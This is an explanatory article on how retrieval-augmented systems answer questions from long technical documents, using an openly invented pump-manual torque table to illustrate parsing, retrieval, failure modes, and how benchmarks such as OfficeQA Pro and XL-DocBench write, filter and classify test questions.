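# Testing question answering over long technical documents: types of question and ways systems fail

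## How a system answers questions from long technical documents

Question answering over long technical documents means answering a question in ordinary language from a manual, standard, company filing or report that may run to hundreds of pages. People have long done this by hand, with a table of contents or a keyword search, which is slow. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (Ha, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which aircraft technicians spent 20 to 40 per cent of their time looking for information in maintenance manuals. Companies now use software for part of this work. The software is built on language models, which are programs that learn to write from large amounts of text.

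Most of this software uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A retriever searches a document collection for passages or pages that bear on the question, and a generator, which is a language model, writes the answer from them. The search is needed because a language model on its own can draw only on its training text. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a client's files as an example of what that text leaves out, and notes that a model tends to invent an answer when it lacks the information. Researchers at Meta AI introduced RAG in 2020, and *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Brown, Roman and Devereux, 2025) still describes later variants by how they differ from that design.

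### An invented pump manual

The example in this part is an invention, and nobody should tighten a real bolt by it. An imaginary company makes industrial pumps and publishes a maintenance manual for them. One page carries a table of torques, in newton-metres (N·m), for the bolts that hold the pipe flanges together. Each bolt size has one value for dry threads and a lower one for lubricated threads. The company has issued the manual as Revision B and later as Revision C, each with its own copy of the table. Set side by side, the two copies read:

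| Flange bolt | Rev. B, dry | Rev. B, lubricated | Rev. C, dry | Rev. C, lubricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M12 | 80 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| M16 | 200 | 150 | 200 | 160 |
| M20 | 390 | 290 | 390 | 290 |

Suppose a mechanic asks what torque Revision C gives for a lubricated M16 bolt, the only value that changed between revisions. A RAG system has to complete six steps to produce the answer, 160 N·m.

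### From the manual to the answer

Before anyone asks a question, the system parses the document, turning a PDF or scan into text and tables that a program can search and a model can read. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), which presents a parsing model, explains that errors at this stage are so serious because every later step reads only the parsed text. If the parser moves a number into a neighbouring column, the system gives a wrong answer from a table that looks undamaged. If it swaps the two column headings of the pump table, the system will report 200 N·m for the lubricated bolt, and no later step can correct the error.

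Real parsers make mistakes of this kind. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) describes a parser that changed the total on a shipping document from USD 426,370.00 to USD 420,370.00 while keeping the correct amount in words. Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026), in *Beyond Top-K*, converted a 780-page financial report of the Indian state of Gujarat and found interest rates of 11.00 per cent that had become 1100, with the decimal point left in the table cell below. Errors that changed the size of a number affected only 0.09 per cent of the rows with figures, but they clustered in a few tables, so a question about one of those tables was unlikely to be answered correctly.

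Next the system splits the parsed text into chunks, often a few hundred words long, which it indexes and retrieves separately. The simplest method cuts at a fixed length with some overlap, regardless of where tables begin or end. In the Gujarat report, the header that gives a figure's unit is a median of 13 lines above the figure, and the two units used, lakh and crore, differ by a factor of 100. When Tamang and colleagues cut the report into chunks of 800 characters, 67.4 per cent of the chunks with table figures contained no unit. They then wrote a splitter that copies the governing headers into each chunk. At 2,000 characters, it reduced the share without a unit from 18.0 to 0.3 per cent, but 28.9 per cent still had no fiscal year, because the report prints the year only once for a table that runs over many pages. A bad cut through the pump table would leave a row reading "M16, 200, 160"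 without the headers that show which number is for dry threads.

The system indexes the chunks so that it can search them, using a sparse index, a dense index, or both. A sparse index records which words occur in which chunks. A dense index stores for each chunk an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

When the question arrives, the retriever scores the chunks against it and returns the best ones. Sparse search matches words, so it is the safer choice for identifiers such as "M16", but it fails when question and document use different words for one thing: Ha and colleagues mention that one aircraft maker's "washer" may be another's "spacer". Dense search copes with such differences and is weaker on exact terms. Many systems therefore run both and merge the two ranked lists, commonly by reciprocal rank fusion. Each chunk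 $c$ gets the score

$$S(c) = \frac{1}{\kappa + \text{rank}_{\text{sparse}}(c)} + \frac{1}{\kappa + \text{rank}_{\text{dense}}(c)}$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant that softens the advantage of the very top places. With $\kappa$ at 60, a chunk in third place on both lists scores 0.0317 and beats a chunk in first place on one list and twentieth on the other, which scores 0.0289.

A slower model, the reranker, then reads the question together with each candidate and reorders the candidates by a more careful score. It would be too slow to run on the whole collection. Azad, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEMS-RAG*, tested a system that answers questions about the United States standard on road signs and signals. Removing the reranker lowered the system's overall score from 88.08 to 83.43 out of 100, while removing either of two other components lowered it by less than a quarter of a point.

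The last step is generation. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) describes the generator's input as an instruction, the user's question and the retrieved chunks. In that paper's test, the instruction tells the model to answer from the supplied text and to say it cannot answer when the text doesn't support an answer. Some of the chunks are usually irrelevant, so the generator has to pick out the useful evidence. For the mechanic's question, it should receive the Revision C table, find the M16 row and the lubricated column, and write "160 N·m".

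### Reading everything, or letting an agent search

A system can also skip the retriever and put the whole document into the model's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. No search can then miss the torque page, provided that it fits. In *XL-DocBench* (2026), a test from researchers at Wuhan University and Microsoft, some models received every page as an image. Others received the text of the pages up to 80 per cent of the window, which left room for the answer. The windows ranged from 128,000 to a million tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the average document was about 227,000 tokens long. The model must still find one row in a very long text, and it processes that text again for every new question. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026) compares this approach with RAG on the manuals of a milling machine, a lathe and a robot arm.

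The other alternative is an agent, a model that searches, reads and runs code over many steps before it answers. According to Tang and colleagues, the difference is that a pipeline's designer fixes the order of steps in advance, whereas an agent chooses while running whether to search, for what and how often. Tamang and colleagues built an agent that uses no embeddings and works directly on the parsed text. It can search for lines that match a pattern, call up an outline of the document, and read any span of lines. If it found the M16 row of a torque table, it could read upwards to the column headings.

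This agent correctly answered 58.8 per cent of 51 questions about the Gujarat report, compared with 15.7 per cent for standard dense retrieval and 35.3 per cent for the best-tuned version of it. Plain sparse search reached 51.0 per cent at about a third of the agent's cost, and with so few questions, its gap with the agent could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against dense search in a document full of similar numbers than for agents.

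Agents also need guidance on which version of a fact to use. *Muted Distillation* (2026) reproduces the instructions for an agent that answers questions from US Treasury publications. The agent is told to prefer the most recent revision unless the question names a date or document, and not to trust the first matching value it finds.

### What makes technical documents hard

The median document in *XL-DocBench* has 211 pages, and that length makes it hard to search. A long financial report would be harder to search than a long novel, because its pages are more alike. In the Gujarat report, table rows make up 86.8 per cent of the lines, and the 58,791 numbers take only 15,960 distinct values, so thousands of rows look nearly alike to a search program.

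The tables in long technical documents are often complicated. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a test by the software company Databricks, uses 89,000 pages of Treasury publications spanning nearly a century. Their tables have nested headings, changing units and extensive footnotes, and later issues often revise figures from earlier ones. Agents given a better-parsed version of the collection scored on average 16.1 per cent higher, in relative terms, than the same agents without it.

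Cross-references are a further difficulty in engineering standards. The road-sign standard that Azad and colleagues used has 678 sections, 485 figures and 68 tables that refer to one another. Each provision belongs to one of four levels of authority, from mandatory rules down to background explanation, and a chunk in isolation may lose the heading that shows which level applies. Cross-references are a larger problem in maintenance work. Ha and colleagues cite one job on a brake-system connector in an Airbus A320 that required 62 sections of the manual and 11 further documents. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) study documentation for chip-design software in *From Chunks to Functional Evidence*. They argue that the main bottleneck in complex technical documentation is often a mismatch between the question and the way the system has organised the material for search, and less often the model's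 reasoning.

Document stores accumulate several versions of the same text, and *GVD* (2026) points out that it becomes hard to tell which version of a requirement to trust. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can make ordinary retrieval fail. The test question asked for the default value of a setting in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a programming library. That version does not have the setting. The page for 2.0 ranked last of seven, behind the pages for later versions that do describe it, because a version number in the question hardly changes the embedding. The pump manual is a harder case, since its two torque tables differ in one digit. *VersionRAG* also notes that when a feature is missing from one version and present in the next, the change itself may not be written down in either.

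### Five questions on the pump manual

Tests mix several types of question because each type requires something different from the system. The rest of the discussion uses one example of each type, all about the invented table.

1. A single-choice question lists options of which exactly one is right. Under Revision C, what is the torque for a lubricated M16 bolt: 150, 160, 200 or 290 N·m? The answer is 160. The wrong options are the old revision's value, the value in the dry column and the value one row down.
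2. A multiple-answer question lists options of which several may be right. (Some tests call this type "multiple-choice".) Under Revision C, which of these bolts need more than 150 N·m: dry M12, dry M16, lubricated M16, lubricated M20? All but the dry M12 do. A system that reads Revision B will also leave out the lubricated M16, which stood at exactly 150.
3. A calculation question has an answer that the system must compute from values in the documents. By what percentage is the lubricated M16 torque in Revision C lower than the dry one? The answer is (200 − 160) / 200, or 20 per cent, a figure that the manual does not print.
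4. A cross-document question needs evidence from two or more documents. Which flange-bolt torque changed between Revision B and Revision C, and by how much? The lubricated M16 value rose by 10 N·m.
5. An unanswerable question has no answer in the documents. What is the torque for a lubricated M24 bolt? Both tables stop at M20, so the right response is that the manual gives no value.

### Measuring the search and measuring the answer

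A test can score the retriever separately from the finished answer. For that, human annotators mark the gold evidence, the pages or passages necessary to answer each question. Recall at $k$ is the share of the gold evidence that appears among the first $k$ results:

$$\text{recall at } k = \frac{\text{gold items among the first } k \text{ results}}{\text{all gold items for the question}}$$

The question comparing the two revisions has two gold pages, one in each manual. If the first five results include the Revision C page but not the other gold page, recall at 5 is one half, and the generator cannot make the comparison from those results. The M24 question has no gold page, so its recall is undefined.

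Ha and colleagues report recall on the 961-page manual for the Cessna 172 light aircraft, using 400 questions that a language model wrote and specialists checked. Recall was 68.95 per cent at 1, 88.12 at 3 and 93.37 at 5. At 5, it was 100 per cent for questions about specifications, such as the torque range for a half-inch tube fitting, but 84 per cent for questions about diagrams. Comparing such figures across publications requires checking how each defines recall, because Azad and colleagues count a question as a full success at 5 if the search finds even one relevant chunk. By their rule, the half-complete search for the two pump tables would score 1.

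Accuracy is the proportion of questions that the system answers correctly. The rule for what counts as correct depends on the type of question. A system with high recall can still answer incorrectly, for example by retrieving the right torque table but copying from the wrong column.

### Four ways to fail

A needless refusal, or over-abstention, occurs when a system declines to answer a question that the supplied text answers. For example, the generator receives the Revision C table, which lists the torque for a lubricated M16 bolt, but replies that the manual does not give one.

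An answer is unsupported if the retrieved text does not justify it, even if the answer is true. For example, the system replies "500 N·m" when asked about the M24 bolt, perhaps because the number fits the pattern of the smaller sizes. The value might be reasonable, but a mechanic who believes it comes from the manual has been misled.

A system can find the right table but read the wrong value from it. For example, it may find the Revision C table but report 200 N·m for the lubricated M16 bolt, which is the value for the dry bolt. This error is hard to catch because the number does appear on the right page.

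Missed evidence means that the search does not return the relevant page. If the retriever returns only the Revision B table, the generator may interpret it correctly and still give the wrong answer, 150. It may also decline to answer, which is the right response to the text it has. Tamang and colleagues encountered this with a trial question about the difference between two figures 47 lines apart in the Gujarat report. The generator correctly responded that it could not answer, because the dense retriever had failed to return both figures.

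A retrieval failure can also cause a wrong answer. Ha and colleagues asked their system how to remove a radio antenna from the Cessna. The procedure is on page 337, but the retriever returned page 338, which has only a diagram, and four other wrong pages. The model wrote a confident five-step procedure from the drawings. It left out the manual's first step, turning off the aircraft's master switch.

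## How the test questions are written and checked

To find out how often a system makes mistakes like these, researchers need a set of questions whose answers they already know. Such a set, with its documents and scoring rules, is called a benchmark, and its list of correct answers is the answer key. The makers choose the documents, write and check the questions and answers, discard some questions and publish the rest. All of these decisions affect the scores, so a result such as 40 per cent correct is hard to interpret without knowing who wrote the questions and which ones the makers removed.

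### Choosing the documents

Test makers mostly use public documents so that they can release the whole test and let others check it. Researchers at Databricks built *OfficeQA Pro* from the Treasury Bulletins, which the US Treasury published monthly from 1939 to 1982 and quarterly after that. Each issue has 100 to 200 pages, and the collection contains more than 26 million numbers. The issues before 1996 are scans of paper. Many of the PDF files contain a hidden layer of machine-readable text, which the researchers deleted so that the test would also measure how well systems read the pages.

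*XL-DocBench* covers more subjects. Its 331 documents, 98,342 pages in total, come from law, finance, engineering, medicine, science and narrative writing. Engineering and other technical documents account for 274 of its 1,519 questions.

A serious drawback of public documents is that a language model may have read them during training. Private documents would avoid this, but outsiders could not check the test.

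### When people write the questions

Databricks, which announced the original OfficeQA test in late 2025, wanted questions that are hard because they take care and time, without requiring a doctorate, and that each have one clearly correct answer a program could check. Its researchers wrote a first set and then brought in annotators from the data-labelling companies SuperAnnotate and Turing. They told the annotators to avoid trivia and to word questions precisely, for example by stating whether a year is fiscal or calendar. USAFacts, a non-profit that analyses government data, helped to check that the questions resembled those a working analyst might ask.

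A second annotator then answered each question from the same PDF pages the writer had used, and a third reviewed the question if the two answers differed. This step catches slips in reading and arithmetic, but it is much less likely to catch a writer's use of the wrong pages, because the second annotator received the same ones. Suppose a writer asks for the torque of a lubricated M16 bolt, mistakenly uses Revision B of the pump manual, and records 150 N·m. The second annotator reads the same page and confirms the answer.

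The next check could expose that error because it used the whole collection. The researchers had AI agents answer the questions, and human reviewers examined those on which the agents' answers conflicted. When an agent had made a mistake, the reviewers kept the question. When the alternative answer was equally correct under the wording, they rewrote the question, and when the alternative was right and the key was wrong, they corrected the key. They repeated the whole process once. An agent that searched both pump manuals might well answer 160, and a reviewer would then see that the question has to name a revision.

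The final test has 133 questions, and a companion set has 113 easier ones. Some questions need a single page and others more than twenty, but only 11 per cent need three or more issues of the Bulletin. About 22 per cent also need a figure from the internet, such as a historical exchange rate, and 3 per cent involve reading a chart. For 62 per cent, the system has to do more than basic arithmetic, such as fitting a regression line. Since 99 per cent of the answers are numbers, a high score would be weak evidence that a system can explain a procedure or find a warning.

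### When models draft and experts verify

Writing questions by hand is slow because each one may require someone to look through hundreds of pages. Models write quickly, but according to *XL-DocBench*, fully automatic generation tends to produce simple look-ups, vague questions or answers without clear evidence. The benchmark therefore used models to draft questions and people to decide which were valid.

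They began by turning each document into a tree. The pages are the leaves, and the nodes above them hold summaries of sections and chapters. For a series of related documents, they joined the trees at a shared root. A model then read the summaries of several branches and drafted a question that should need all of them. To test whether it really did, the makers applied a leave-one-branch-out condition:

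$$A(q, B_{-i}) = 0 \quad \text{for each } i = 1, \dots, n$$

Here $q$ is the draft question, $n$ is the number of selected branches, and $B_{-i}$ is the content of all of them except branch $i$. $A$ is 1 if a language model judges that this content answers the question, and 0 if not. Hiding any single branch must make the question unanswerable.

For example, the selected branches might be the two torque tables in the pump manual, one from each revision. The question "Which torque changed between the revisions?" passes because nobody can answer it without both tables. The question "What torque does Revision C give for a lubricated M16 bolt?" fails because it can be answered without the Revision B table.

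The condition covers only the selected branches, so it can miss evidence elsewhere in the document. If the front matter of Revision C contained a list of changes, a reader could answer the comparison question from that list alone, and the check would not detect this. *XL-DocBench* notes that passing does not prove the evidence is the smallest possible set.

For each draft that passed, the pipeline opened the tree one level at a time and rewrote the question using the newly visible details. At each step, a model scored the question for answerability, ambiguity and depth of reasoning. The pipeline then added a provisional answer, candidate evidence and a verification rule for judging answers. The instructions to the drafting model ruled out yes-or-no answers, questions that only require counting, and arithmetic on page numbers.

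This produced 3,550 draft questions. Then 194 experts, who could see the full documents, answered the questions again, marked the supporting pages and quotations, and repaired or rejected faulty items. Of the drafts, 2,104 (59.3 per cent) passed. The makers then removed 585 as too easy, leaving 1,519.

*Evaluating Long-Context Question & Answer Systems*, a practical guide to building such tests, describes NovelQA, a test about novels with questions written by English literature students. Reviewers accepted 79.4 per cent of these questions and rejected about one in five, whereas about two in five model-drafted questions did not pass in *XL-DocBench*. The comparison is rough because the two tests had different standards.

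The experts also marked fewer evidence pages than the automatic stage had proposed, an average of 2.30 per question instead of 9.13. The leave-one-branch-out check was meant to remove questions that can be answered from one part of a document, but 416 of the final questions have only one evidence page. The model judge may have been too lenient, or the later rewriting may have simplified some questions. Either way, the automatic check does not guarantee that a question needs evidence from several places.

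Of the finished questions, 1,103 need more than one page, 556 involve tables, charts or figures, and 165 need related documents. Another 218 have no answer in the documents. The makers list possible bias in style as a limitation because models drafted all the questions.

### When agents write and people review last

Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2* describes a more automated process, which the company adopted because the manual work on the first test had been slow and costly. The new test uses the US government's accounts of receipts and expenditures from 1793 to 2024, which fill about 1,400 PDFs and 120,000 pages. A program randomly chose a period, an analytical method, a number of source documents, and a topic from a list drawn up with USAFacts. An agent then searched the collection for matching evidence and wrote a question with a traceable chain of reasoning.

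Other agents tried to solve each question from scratch, and a verification agent reviewed their solutions. Finally, people reviewed the remaining questions, along with solutions from additional models, and kept only those whose interpretation and answer they found unambiguously correct.

This process is cheaper, but its checks are less independent than they look. The writing agent and the solving agents may be built on similar models and so make the same reading mistakes. For example, the oldest accounts use "do." for "ditto", and if every agent misread it the same way, they would all agree on a wrong answer. The human reviewers might catch that, but they saw the question, the proposed answer, the reasoning and the evidence together, so their check was not fully independent either.

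Seeing the proposed answer first can influence a reviewer. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), which concerns reasoning from conflicting evidence, let second reviewers read the first reviewers' complete work. They accepted 673 of 800 records unchanged, including all 343 records in three of the batches. The first reviewers may have done well, but this agreement isn't enough to establish that, and the paper presents the figures only as a measure of verification consistency. The annotators for *OfficeQA Pro* provided stronger evidence because they answered the questions afresh, although they started from pages that someone else had chosen.

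The second version has only 90 questions, but they draw on an average of 6.7 documents each, and some draw on as many as 24. Around 7 per cent require reading a chart or figure, and 10 per cent need information from the web. A small test gives less precise scores. The last column of the table below gives the 95 per cent margin of error for a system that answers half the questions correctly, assuming the questions are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones.

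| Test | Documents | Who wrote the questions | Who checked them | Questions | Margin at a score of 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OfficeQA Pro* | 89,000 pages of Treasury Bulletins | People | Further annotators, then reviewers where agents' answers conflicted | 133 | ± 8.5 points |
| *XL-DocBench* | 331 documents, 98,342 pages | Models | 194 experts | 1,519 | ± 2.5 points |
| OfficeQA Pro V2 | About 120,000 pages of federal accounts | Agents | Solving and verifying agents, then people | 90 | ± 10.3 points |

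On the 90 questions, two systems that score 45 and 52 per cent may therefore be equally good. The larger test can show whether one is better, but its size doesn't make up for any flaws in the questions.

### Tests on technical material

Much technical documentation is less like government accounts than like reports full of measurements, site descriptions and procedures. In *WeQA*, Meyur, Phan and colleagues (2025) at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States built a test on such material, using research articles and environmental impact studies about wind-energy projects. People who assess a proposed wind farm may have to read hundreds of pages of these.

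The language model GPT-4 wrote the questions from pieces of text. Experts in the field then picked out good examples, which the researchers added to the prompt for the model to imitate. Most questions made this way could be answered from a single sentence. To get questions that covered more text, the researchers had GPT-4 condense passages of more than 15 sentences into summaries of five to eight sentences, then write questions from those. They also extracted tables and generated questions from them. People checked the answers.

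The result is a set of 2,072 questions of seven kinds:

| Kind of question | Number |
|---|---|
| Comparison | 393 |
| Closed (yes or no) | 382 |
| Rhetorical | 324 |
| Evaluation | 273 |
| Open | 270 |
| Recall | 258 |
| Process | 172 |

The mixture is broader than in the Treasury tests but harder to grade. A guesser has an even chance of getting a yes-or-no question right, which is a good reason to exclude such questions, as *XL-DocBench* does. The rhetorical questions may not call for a direct answer, so they are an odd choice for testing whether a system can find facts.

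All the models that Meyur and colleagues tested scored close to zero on the evaluation and comparison questions. The researchers took the low scores as a sign of a robust and challenging test. They may be right, since a question written from a summary may draw on many sentences at once. Some of these questions may also be unclear, or their answers too narrow. GPT-4 wrote the questions, took the test and was one of the two models that graded it. Low scores alone are not enough to tell whether a question is hard or bad, so the researchers would also need to know how well human experts do on the same questions.

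Writing questions from summaries is an established method, which the guide to long-context evaluation traces to NarrativeQA, a test on novels and film scripts. Its annotators saw only plot summaries, while the systems had to answer from the full text. The aim was to stop systems from finding answers by matching the words of the question to a sentence in the text.

Meyur and colleagues mention related tests on nuclear science and environmental impact statements. Ha and colleagues' questions cover an equipment manual for the Cessna 172, and Azad and colleagues' work covers an engineering standard for road signs.

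### Removing questions that a model can answer from memory

If a model knows an answer from its training, a correct reply is no evidence that it can search or read. Test makers therefore usually pose each question without any documents and discard the ones that a model still gets right. *OfficeQA Pro* ran this filter with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, the strongest models its team had at the time. The models had memorised a surprising range of financial history. Some could work out the average interest rates that the Treasury market in December 1995 implied for a future period. The filter left 246 questions.

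*XL-DocBench* gives a model judge only the question, and the judge rejects it if the answer follows from general knowledge, from details such as a document's title, or from the question's wording. This filter removed more draft questions than any other. Databricks removed questions from the second version of its benchmark that a model could answer with a web search alone.

The question about the dry M12 bolt in the pump manual might be removed. General torque charts list figures near 80 N·m for a bolt of that size, so a model could answer correctly without the manual. The changed value for the lubricated M16 bolt in Revision C is a safer test, because a model would be unlikely to answer 160 without the manual.

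This filter rightly lowers scores by removing points that systems would have earned without reading the documents. It becomes less effective as new models come out. *OfficeQA Pro* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which came out after the filtering, could answer some of the remaining questions from memory. The paper therefore also includes a run without documents, in which every model got fewer than 3 per cent of the questions exactly right. A test that is still in use needs such a run for each new model.

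### Removing questions that current systems get right

Test makers also remove easy questions, because a test can't rank systems that all score 95 per cent. *OfficeQA Pro* ran the two strongest agents then available on its 246 remaining questions. The 113 questions that both agents answered correctly became the easy set, and the other 133 became the main test.

Scoring only the hard questions lowers an agent's score even though the agent is no worse. Suppose one of these agents answered 172 of the 246 questions correctly, or 70 per cent. That includes all 113 easy questions, so it answered 59 of the 133 hard ones correctly, or 44 per cent. Databricks' first announcement shows a drop of this size, with every system scoring below 70 per cent on the full set and only around 40 per cent on the hardest part.

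The filter can also change how systems compare. In an invented example, systems A and B each get 60 of 100 questions right. Both are right on 40, only A is right on another 20, only B on another 20, and neither on the last 20.

| Questions kept | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 60% | 60% |
| The 60 that A and B did not both get right | 33% | 33% |
| The 40 that A got wrong | 0% | 50% |

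Dropping only the questions that both systems got right treats the two equally, but it puts them at a disadvantage against a system that wasn't used in the filtering. If such a system, C, also got 60 of the 100 questions right, it would probably score between 33 and 60 per cent on the questions kept. *OfficeQA Pro* compares newer models with the two that its makers used for filtering, so part of any lead that the newer ones have on the hard set may come from this selection.

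The last row of the table is the more serious case, and Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) came close to it in *HMARS*. In their system, many small models each read a section of a long document and pass the relevant pages to a stronger model. To compare it with ordinary dense retrieval, they had GPT-5.1 write 10 to 15 questions about each of 29 documents. They kept a question only if it needed at least four chunks of evidence and ordinary retrieval found no more than half of them. The retriever returned as many chunks as the question had pieces of evidence. On the 195 questions they kept, it had found an average of 33.8 per cent of the evidence.

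The filter used the same embedding model as the ordinary retrieval system in the comparison. The test therefore consists of questions on which that retriever had already done badly, which favors any rival with different weaknesses. Even so, the new system's advantage in the final answers was small. When ordinary retrieval could return 20 chunks, it got 149 of the 195 questions right, compared with about 155 for the new system, and it did slightly better on questions that call for inference.

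Li and colleagues describe the test as diagnostic and recommend adding more natural tasks. The test is useful for studying what happens when ordinary retrieval misses evidence. It doesn't show how often retrieval misses evidence in practice, and it can't show which system would do better on users' actual questions.

### Ambiguous questions and wrong answers in the key

A question is ambiguous if a careful reader can defend more than one answer. "What is the torque for an M16 bolt?" has three answers in the pump manuals, 150, 160 and 200 N·m, depending on the revision and the state of the threads. Stating these conditions removes the ambiguity, but can make the question sound unlike something an analyst would ask a colleague. One question in *OfficeQA Pro*, for example, specifies the months to add up, the price index for the inflation adjustment, which bank's version of the index to use, and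 the number of decimal places.

Some questions still leave conditions unstated. An example question in Databricks' second version is about a trend in spending on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, but refers only to "the reported annual Medicare outlay figures". According to the accompanying explanation, the answer depends on the revised figures, which the Treasury printed a year later. An agent instructed to prefer the latest revision, like the one described earlier for Treasury publications, will use the revised figures. Another agent could reasonably use the figures as first printed and be marked wrong.

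Human judges also disagree. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, three reviewers rated the evidence in 100 items as supporting, partly supporting or irrelevant, and all three agreed on 83. Such disagreement limits how precise a score can be when the answer depends on judgement, which is one reason test makers like numerical answers.

An answer key can also be wrong, which causes the test to mark correct answers as errors. *AGORA* (2026), a test in which agents answer questions from archives of workplace documents, includes an audit of its key. Graduate researchers answered 40 of its questions without seeing the key, each working only on questions they had not helped to write, and got 33 right. They then reviewed all 40 using the reference reasoning and confirmed the key's answer to each one, including the seven they had missed.

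This is good evidence that the reasoning behind the key is sound, but weaker evidence that the questions are unambiguous, because someone who follows the reference reasoning also adopts its interpretation of the question. The sample was also small. If 7 per cent of the answers in a key were wrong, a random sample of 40 would still contain no errors about one time in twenty.

Filtering out easy questions raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. A good system's correct answer is marked wrong when the key is wrong, so the question looks hard and stays in the test, while easy questions with correct keys are removed. If five of the 246 questions (2 per cent) that went into the last filter of *OfficeQA Pro* had wrong keys, all five would probably stay in and make up nearly 4 per cent of the final 133. The review of conflicting agent answers was a sensible precaution against this, but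 the makers still revised some questions after announcing the test, which is one reason the scores in the paper differ from those first announced.

### Answers that leak

Once a test is published, later models may train on web pages that contain its questions and answers. The guide to long-context evaluation warns that well-known tests are probably already in the training data, and advises developers to write questions about their own documents. Even when the questions are new, models may have seen the documents during training, as *XL-DocBench* acknowledges about its public sources.

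An agent with web access can also find the answers while it takes the test. All the questions in *OfficeQA Pro* are on the code-sharing site GitHub, with answers and links to the source documents. Blocking internet access would prevent this, but 22 per cent of the questions require outside figures. When the researchers ran models with web search, they found no sign that any had used the published set. They acknowledged the risk and said the result partly reflected the models' limited search ability. Models with better search would therefore be more likely to find the answers.

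Databricks withheld the second version of its test until a live competition, in which 11 university teams ran their agents on a collection they had not seen. It then released the questions and documents publicly, so the same problem now applies to them. The company recommends using the new test to check systems that developers built using the old one, since developers who adjust a system after each run can fit it to particular questions without copying any answers.

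Test makers can also keep some questions secret, read the agents' search logs, or invent documents that no model has been trained on. A pump company that tests a system on its own unpublished manuals already has most of this protection, as long as it sets aside some questions that its developers never use.

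## How questions are sorted into types

Test makers sort questions into types so that they can report a score for each. Separate scores might show that a system looks up values reliably but calculates badly. The five pump questions cover a typical list of types, whose names describe different things. "Single-choice" and "multiple-answer" describe the form of the answer. "Calculation" describes the reasoning, "cross-document" describes where the evidence is, and "unanswerable" means there is no answer to find.

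### Four properties of a question

Every question has all four properties, although its label usually names only one.

| Pump question | Form of the answer | Where the evidence lies | Reasoning operation | Does an answer exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision C torque for a lubricated M16 bolt | One option out of four | One row of one table | Looking up a value | Yes |
| Revision C bolts that need more than 150 N·m | Several options out of four | Three rows of one table | Comparing each value with a limit | Yes |
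| Percentage gap between the dry and lubricated M16 torques | A number | One row of one table | Subtracting and dividing | Yes |
| Torque that changed between the revisions | A bolt and a number | Two documents | Comparing two tables | Yes |
| Torque for a lubricated M24 bolt | A statement that the manual gives no value | Nowhere | Looking up a value | No |

The properties can combine in almost any way. "By what percentage did the lubricated M16 torque rise from Revision B to Revision C?" is both a calculation question and a cross-document question (the answer is 10 / 150, or 6.7 per cent). With four percentages to choose from, it is also a single-choice question. The same question about the M24 bolt is a calculation question with no answer. If a list of question types allows only one label per question, its makers have to pick one of these properties, and two teams may pick differently.

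Some recent lists classify the properties separately. Brehme and Jatowt (2026), in *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD*, describe a program that writes test questions from a company's own documents. They sort questions by how the retriever has to work. In parallel retrieval, the question names everything to look up, such as two cities whose populations are to be compared. In sequential retrieval, one result supplies the search term for the next, as when finding the capital of the country where a person was born. Yes-or-no questions and questions about time can follow either pattern, so Brehme and Jatowt treat them as extra tags. *CoverSynth* (2026), which describes another question generator, lists eight "intents" and classifies answerability separately. The intents include procedural questions (how to do something) and diagnostic questions (why something happens or where a fault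 lies), both of which maintenance mechanics often ask.

### Twelve reasoning types

*XL-DocBench* assigns each of its 1,519 questions one of twelve reasoning types. The definitions below are interpretations of its labels, and the examples are invented. The examples assume that the pump manual also has a parts list naming M12, M16, M20 and M24 bolts, and a service checklist that still gives 150 N·m for the lubricated M16 bolt.

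| Type | What the question asks for | Example from Revision C of the pump manual |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | How two or more items differ | Which needs more torque, a dry M16 or a lubricated M20 bolt? (The M20) |
| Reference chain | A fact at the end of one or more pointers | The assembly chapter refers to the torque table. What does the table give for a lubricated M16 bolt? (160) |
| Ranking | An item's place in an order | Which lubricated bolt has the second-highest torque? (M16) |
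| Coverage | Which items on a list another part of the document deals with | Which bolts on the parts list have a torque? (M12, M16, M20) |
| Reconciliation | The answer that settles a mismatch | The checklist and the table disagree on the lubricated M16 bolt. Which value applies? (160) |
| Set difference | Items in one place that are missing from another | Which bolt on the parts list has no torque? (M24) |
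| Unanswerable | Something the documents do not contain | What is the torque for a lubricated M24 bolt? |
| Temporal | A fact about dates or order | Which revision introduced the 160 N·m value? (C) |
| Compliance | Whether a case satisfies a rule or falls under an exception | A mechanic set lubricated M12 and M16 bolts to 60 and 200. Which setting is wrong? (M16) |
| Counterfactual | The result if one fact were different | What would the lubricated M16 torque be if it were 10 per cent higher? (176) |
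| Aggregation | One figure from several | What is the mean lubricated torque? (170) |
| Consistency | Whether statements agree | Which checklist value contradicts the table? (150 for M16) |

The paper calls these types mutually exclusive because each question has a single label, but the examples for coverage and set difference suggest that the types overlap. Questions in the public release of *XL-DocBench* show the same overlap. One set-difference question, on a handbook about measuring devices, asks which unit is allowed for fabric-measuring devices but not listed for wire and cordage. A coverage question, on a handbook about refugee status, asks which category of legal instrument one section lists beyond the two treaties on the title page. To answer either question, a reader has to take the items in one place and remove those that appear in another.

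Reconciliation questions are also similar to consistency questions. A consistency question asks the reader to find a conflict, while a reconciliation question asks which version to use. The mismatch may be small. For example, the glossary in a US Bureau of Reclamation maintenance handbook cuts off a software system's name mid-word, and a question that begins "Reconciling" asks for the full name, which another section gives.

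The published percentages imply that 214 questions are labeled "unanswerable", but 218 have no answer in the documents, so at least four of those must be labeled as another type.

### Ten categories for company documents

Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) invented a software company for *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* and had language models write roughly 500,000 documents for it, including chats, emails, support tickets and wiki pages. Their 500 questions fall into ten categories based on three of the four properties, leaving out the form of the answer.

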